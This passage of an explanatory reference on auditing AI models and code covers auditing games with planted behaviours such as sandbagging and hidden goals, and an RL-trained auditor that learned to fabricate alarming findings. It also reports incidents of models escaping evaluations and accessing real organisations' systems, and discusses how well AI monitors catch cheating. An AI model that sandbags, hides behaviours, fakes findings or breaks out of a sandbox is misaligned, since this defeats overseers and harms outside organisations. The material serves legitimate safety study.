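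People can't play such a game twice, because they know the answer after the first time. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore replaced the human auditors with an AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. They planted 14 behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests, in four versions of a model each, and trained all 56 models not to confess. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and could make ten guesses per investigation.

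With ordinary chat alone, the agent identified the behaviour 35.5 percent of the time. The best extra tool, which had another model write many texts for the audited model to continue, raised this to 58.0 percent. Success also depended on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. Averaged across the tools, it was 51.3 percent for the training method that was easiest to audit and 22.2 percent for the hardest, so an auditor who had practised only on the easiest would have been overconfident.

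Researchers can also use planted behaviours to train auditors. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) first rewarded an AI auditor for alarming transcripts, and then for naming the planted behaviour. It learned to manufacture alarming findings or to announce conclusions it had not established. Having a judge compare two investigations of the same model worked better, and they had to include models with nothing planted to keep false alarms low. The resulting auditor, also based on Haiku 4.5, scored 72.7 for audit quality, compared with 68.0 for the larger Claude Opus 4.6.

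These games leave out problems that nobody planted. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that a short, specific course of training changes a small part of a model, which may make the behaviour easier to detect than one that emerges gradually. Each behaviour they trained can also be described in one sentence, whereas a real problem may be one that nobody has described yet. But Taylor and colleagues think that models deliberately trained to sandbag may be harder to catch than models that sandbag by accident, whose written reasoning might reveal it. So we don't know whether success rates in these games overstate or understate how well real audits would do.

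### Comparing separate auditors

Two auditors who work separately can estimate how many flaws they have missed without planting any. Ecologists use a similar method, called capture-recapture, to estimate fish populations. They mark one catch, release it and count how many marked fish turn up in the next.

Suppose one auditor finds 20 flaws and the other finds 15, with ten on both lists. The second auditor found half of the first one's flaws. If that auditor also found half of all flaws, the total is

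20 × 15 / 10 = 30

They have found 25 between them, so about five remain.

This estimate is too low when the same flaws are hard for both auditors. In the earlier example of 100 flaws, half of them easy and half hard, each auditor finds 50 on average, and 41 are on both lists. The formula gives 50 × 50 / 41, or about 61 flaws. Since the auditors have found 59 between them, they would conclude that two remain, when there are 41.

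A large overlap between two auditors' findings can mean that few flaws remain or that both auditors are good at finding the same ones. A small overlap is more informative because it usually means that many flaws remain, unless the auditors divided the work. In 2000, Lionel Briand and colleagues tested several versions of this method, which uses the overlap to estimate how many flaws remain, on real software inspections. When there were too few inspectors, no version was accurate enough, and the estimates could be much too low. They recommended a version that allows for some flaws being harder to find than others.

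Capture-recapture takes at least twice as much work as a single audit, and somebody has to decide whether two differently worded reports describe the same flaw. Its estimate of the total number of flaws is best treated as a minimum.

### Changing the method

A logic bug, such as the negative fare, makes a program break a rule it should follow, usually without crashing. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) compares four ways of using AI to find such bugs and concludes that the simplest worked best.

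*Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes an experiment using 21 known bugs in the database SQLite and three libraries that handle images or compressed data. The researchers gave Claude Mythos 5 the code from before each bug was repaired, and the model had three attempts per bug with each method. A bug counted as found if the model supplied an input on which the repaired and unrepaired versions gave different results. In half of the trials, the researchers also told the model which rule the code was supposed to follow.

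In code review, the model read the code and tested suspected flaws. In an informal proof, it tried to argue in ordinary language that the code was correct, which can reveal a step that doesn't hold. Symbolic execution treats the inputs as unknowns and calculates which values lead to each path through the program. The fourth method was fuzzing with the model's help.

| Method | Bugs found from the code alone | Bugs found when also given the rule |
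|---|---|---|
| Code review | 11 | 20 |
| Informal proof | 8 | 21 |
| Symbolic execution | 0 | 2 |
| Fuzzing | 0 | 1 |

The main difficulty seems to have been working out the rule. Once the model had the rule, review and informal proof found nearly everything. A reader can often infer a rule from names, comments and the way the rest of the program uses a function. For example, someone who sees a function called `fare_per_adult` can guess that it should never return a negative number, but a fuzzer can't check this unless somebody writes the rule down.

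But a missing rule only partly explains the poor results of the two more elaborate methods. Fuzzing found only one bug even when the model had the rule, perhaps because inputs that trigger the bugs were rare. In the symbolic execution trials, the model found 13 bugs by reading the code, but the execution engine confirmed only two of them.

The experiment used the repaired version as its oracle, but nobody has a repaired version when looking for new bugs. The bugs were also public, so a model might have remembered some of them. The researchers tried to measure this by asking the models about the bugs without showing them the code. The team later found previously undisclosed bugs in macOS, the Rust compiler and a part of Linux, so review also works without a known answer. Results also varied by model. Using code review without the rule, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one of the 21 bugs, Opus 4.5 found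 five and Mythos 5.2 found 15.

Elaborate tools can still be worth building when they supply a rule to check the code against or make the code easier to understand. *Combining Agentic AI and Lightweight Formal Methods To Find Bugs* (Katsura, 2026) reports that an AI agent wrote detailed specifications for pKVM, a program that keeps virtual machines apart. This exposed four substantial, previously unknown bugs and took less than a month of human work. *Auditing in the age of (good enough) AI* (Dahlgren, 2026) describes a longer audit, in which the security company Trail of Bits spent six months having AI agents build tools for an unfamiliar programming language. The tools found a flaw that would have let an attacker forge signatures and steal money.

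Existing test frameworks are also useful for checking what a new method finds. Materialize's *Finding Bugs using LLMs* describes how the database company found hundreds of bugs that its extensive tests had missed. Its engineers used the test frameworks they already had to confirm which suspected bugs were real.

A new method can also miss flaws that the old one found. In one of the AuditBench experiments, the agent could read summaries of conversations that Petri, an automated auditing tool, had already held with the suspect model. It then identified models that defer too readily to users in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17 with chat alone. But it identified models that hid information to protect animals in only 37 runs, down from 60, because it relied on the summaries and explored less. An auditor who wants both sets of findings should run the new method as a separate audit and keep the old one.

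### Changing the reader

Outsiders haven't grown used to the system and have no reason to defend it. Outside reviewers found the weak premise about oversight in Google DeepMind's safety case. But outsiders need time to learn the system, and they often arrive late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model can't catch problems that arise earlier in development, when the developer is already using the model internally. Apollo wants outside evaluators to have the same access as employees. It is moving into that role itself, so it has an interest in the conclusion, but its point about timing is sound.

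The best evidence on rotation, or replacing the reader on a schedule, comes from financial auditing. Lennox, Wu and Zhang (2014) studied Chinese companies that had to change the partner in charge of their audit. Auditors made more corrections to the accounts in the new partner's first year and in the old partner's last. These results suggest that fresh readers notice more, and that people check more carefully when a successor is about to see their work. The findings may not apply to reviewing code or AI evaluations. Rotation also has a drawback, since a new reader lacks what the old one knew.

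AI auditors are much cheaper than people per page, but a second model may miss the same flaws as the first. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen at random among three wrong answers. Models from the same company made more similar errors, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies. Goel and colleagues reached a similar conclusion that year in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, and found that models acting as judges gave higher scores to models similar to themselves. Choosing a second AI auditor from a different company therefore doesn't guarantee that it will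 miss different things, so developers should measure whether it does.

Even a good AI auditor produces many false alarms when misbehaviour is rare. In *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, Hall and Thompson (2026) gave models transcripts of AI agents, which people had already labelled. When the auditors were set to flag 5 percent of the transcripts without misbehaviour, the best caught nearly all cheating on tasks and about 80 percent of sandbagging. If 100 of 10,000 transcripts contained sandbagging, such an auditor would flag about 80 of those and 495 of the others, so about one flag in seven would be correct.

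Hall and Thompson also describe METR's investigation of an incident in which OpenAI's models broke out of a test and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR spent about $400,000 on AI analysis of roughly 1,300 very long transcripts. It warned that GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models it used, often uncritically adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading.

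An AI auditor's instructions can change the result as much as the choice of model under test. Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026), in *Audit tools of the trade*, used Petri to measure cheating on impossible coding tasks, scored from 1 to 10. When they gave the auditor transcripts from a related benchmark, the score rose in all four combinations of auditor and model, in one case from 1.7 to 6.1. The summary of the benchmark's paper alone produced most of this effect. Giving the auditor a real program to imitate lowered one score from 4.8 to 1.3. Developers should keep the auditor's instructions fixed when comparing successive models, but also vary them sometimes, since a low score may only mean that the auditor didn't try the right situation.

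### Removing what nobody needs

Removing a risky part is sometimes easier than auditing it. If the fare function took the number of adults directly, instead of subtracting children from riders, an input of one rider and two children could no longer produce a negative fare. The function would still crash for a group with no adults, but reviewers would have one less thing to check.

*Using Claude to reduce the attack surface of code* (Rohlf, 2026) applies this idea to 25 open-source projects. A program's attack surface is the part an attacker can reach. Claude mapped the reachable code and looked for parts that could be removed or restricted. *Claude flagged 493 issues reducing the attack surface of OSS code* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the work covered more than five million lines and 17,000 settings. That averages about 680 settings per project, which form roughly 230,000 pairs, far too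 many for people to test by hand.

Claude found 162 combinations of settings that affected security but that the software accepted without a warning. In 94 of these, the settings switched off a protection. One such conflict had existed for 21 years. The first setting required everyone who connected to a server to prove their identity with a certificate. The second was meant only to delay that check but cancelled it instead, so the server accepted anyone. Each setting could look correct to someone who reviewed it alone.

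Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic finds 94 cases where open-source projects drop security controls without warning*, describes another case in OpenSSH, a program for logging in to computers remotely. Strangers could reach about 4,500 lines of experimental encryption code even when the administrator had disallowed that encryption method, because the program processed a key before checking whether its type was allowed. The maintainers moved the check earlier. Claude then found two gaps in the fix, one of which let a stranger misstate the key's type.

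Reducing what attackers can reach also protects against flaws that nobody has found, which no other method here does. But the flaws stay in the code, and somebody may later make that code reachable again. Removing a feature can annoy the people who use it. The 493 issues measure how much unnecessary exposure there was, not how many attacks the changes would prevent.

### Giving assumptions an owner and an expiry date

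An assumption register lists the premises that a check depends on. For each premise, it records what would show it to be false, when somebody last checked it, who is responsible for it, and when the next check is due. If that person does nothing by then, the premise counts as unsupported.

How often an owner should recheck a premise depends on how quickly things change. Suppose a premise has a 5 percent chance of becoming false with each new model, and that a recheck always detects this and leads to a repair. On average, the premise will be false for about 7 percent of models if the owner rechecks it every four models, and 23 percent if the owner rechecks it every 12.

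A fixed date for review isn't enough, because the reason to doubt an earlier result may come from outside the company. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident on 21 July 2026. In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published nine days later, Anthropic explains that the disclosure led it to reread its existing test transcripts. It found three cases in which a Claude model had reached the internet during an evaluation and gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems.

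Software can enforce part of such a register. Matsakis (2026), in *'Trust but verify'; or, 'the correctness ratchet'*, proposes that when an AI agent makes a judgment no program can check, it should record its reasons and the files it relied on. If any of those files changes, an automatic check fails until an agent has reconsidered the judgment. Other agents can review the reasons even when nothing has changed. At the bus company, a note that the function relies on the booking form would have triggered a review when somebody edited the form, but not when the phone app bypassed it, because the form stayed the same. *The Jagged Neurosymbolic Frontier* describes a more active version, in which AI auditors write down their assumptions about the code and a fuzzer then searches for inputs that violate them.

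No controlled trial seems to have shown that assumption registers reduce missed flaws. Matsakis describes a technique still under development, and Anthropic's review is one case in which rechecking was worthwhile. The Nimrod's safety case is a reason for caution, because it was also a register of hazards, many of them still open. A register can help only if somebody has the authority to stop a release when an entry expires.

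### A worked audit plan

Suppose a developer releases a new model every ten weeks, tests each one on the 500 chemistry questions from the start of this reference, and has another model grade the answers. In its safety case, the developer claims that a model scoring below 35 percent can't give a novice serious help with making a dangerous chemical. The plan below uses invented numbers.

| When | What the team re-runs | What the team re-questions |
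|---|---|---|
| Every release | All 500 questions, on the new model and the previous one | Whether the grader still works, using 50 answers known to be right and 50 known to be wrong |
| Every release | The same 30 questions after brief training on correct answers to other questions | Whether the model was doing its best |
| Every six months | A blind test with two copies of a model, one secretly told to do badly | Whether the team can tell which is which |
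| Every six months | Nothing | Whether the answer key is right, with two chemists separately checking the same 100 answers |
| Every year | Nothing | Whether a low score still supports the claim, with a new outside expert who tries to show that it doesn't |
| When a model gains tools or memory, or another developer reports a relevant incident | The tests that the change affects | Every premise it might make false, including by rereading old transcripts |

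The team also keeps a register of premises:

| Premise | Owner | What would show it to be false | Expires |
|---|---|---|---|
| The grader recognises correct answers | Evaluation engineer | It rejects answers known to be right | At the next release |
| The model did its best | A second engineer | Its score jumps after brief training | At the next release |
| The answer key is right | Staff chemist | Reviewers find errors | After six months |
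| The real task is at least as hard as the questions | Outside expert | A novice succeeds with help from a low-scoring model | After a year, or when the model gains tools |

The register has no entry requiring that the questions stay out of the training data, because memorised answers would raise the score, and only a score that is too low would undermine this safety case. A model that recognised the questions might do badly on purpose, but the second premise covers that. The outside expert should test the last premise with a harmless task of similar difficulty.

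Suppose the previous model scored 33 percent and the new one scores 31. Re-running the questions alone would suggest a small decline. But the grader now accepts only 38 of the 50 right answers, down from 48, because the new model writes longer explanations. It still accepts two of the 50 wrong ones. Correcting for these errors gives

previous model: (0.33 − 0.04) / (0.96 − 0.04) = 31.5%

new model: (0.31 − 0.04) / (0.76 − 0.04) = 37.5%

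The new model has passed the threshold. The two chemists then compare the errors they found in the 100 answers they checked. One found six and the other found four, with three in common. Capture-recapture puts the total at eight, or about 40 in the whole key, which is probably a minimum. If the model never matches a wrong answer in the key, its real accuracy is about 41 percent.

At 20 minutes per answer, each chemist needs 33 hours, while rerunning the grader's 100 control answers takes almost no work. The engineer should add the longer answers that the grader rejected to the control set, so that the next grader has to pass them too. Until the developer has a new argument for this model's safety, the old one should not count towards a decision to release it.
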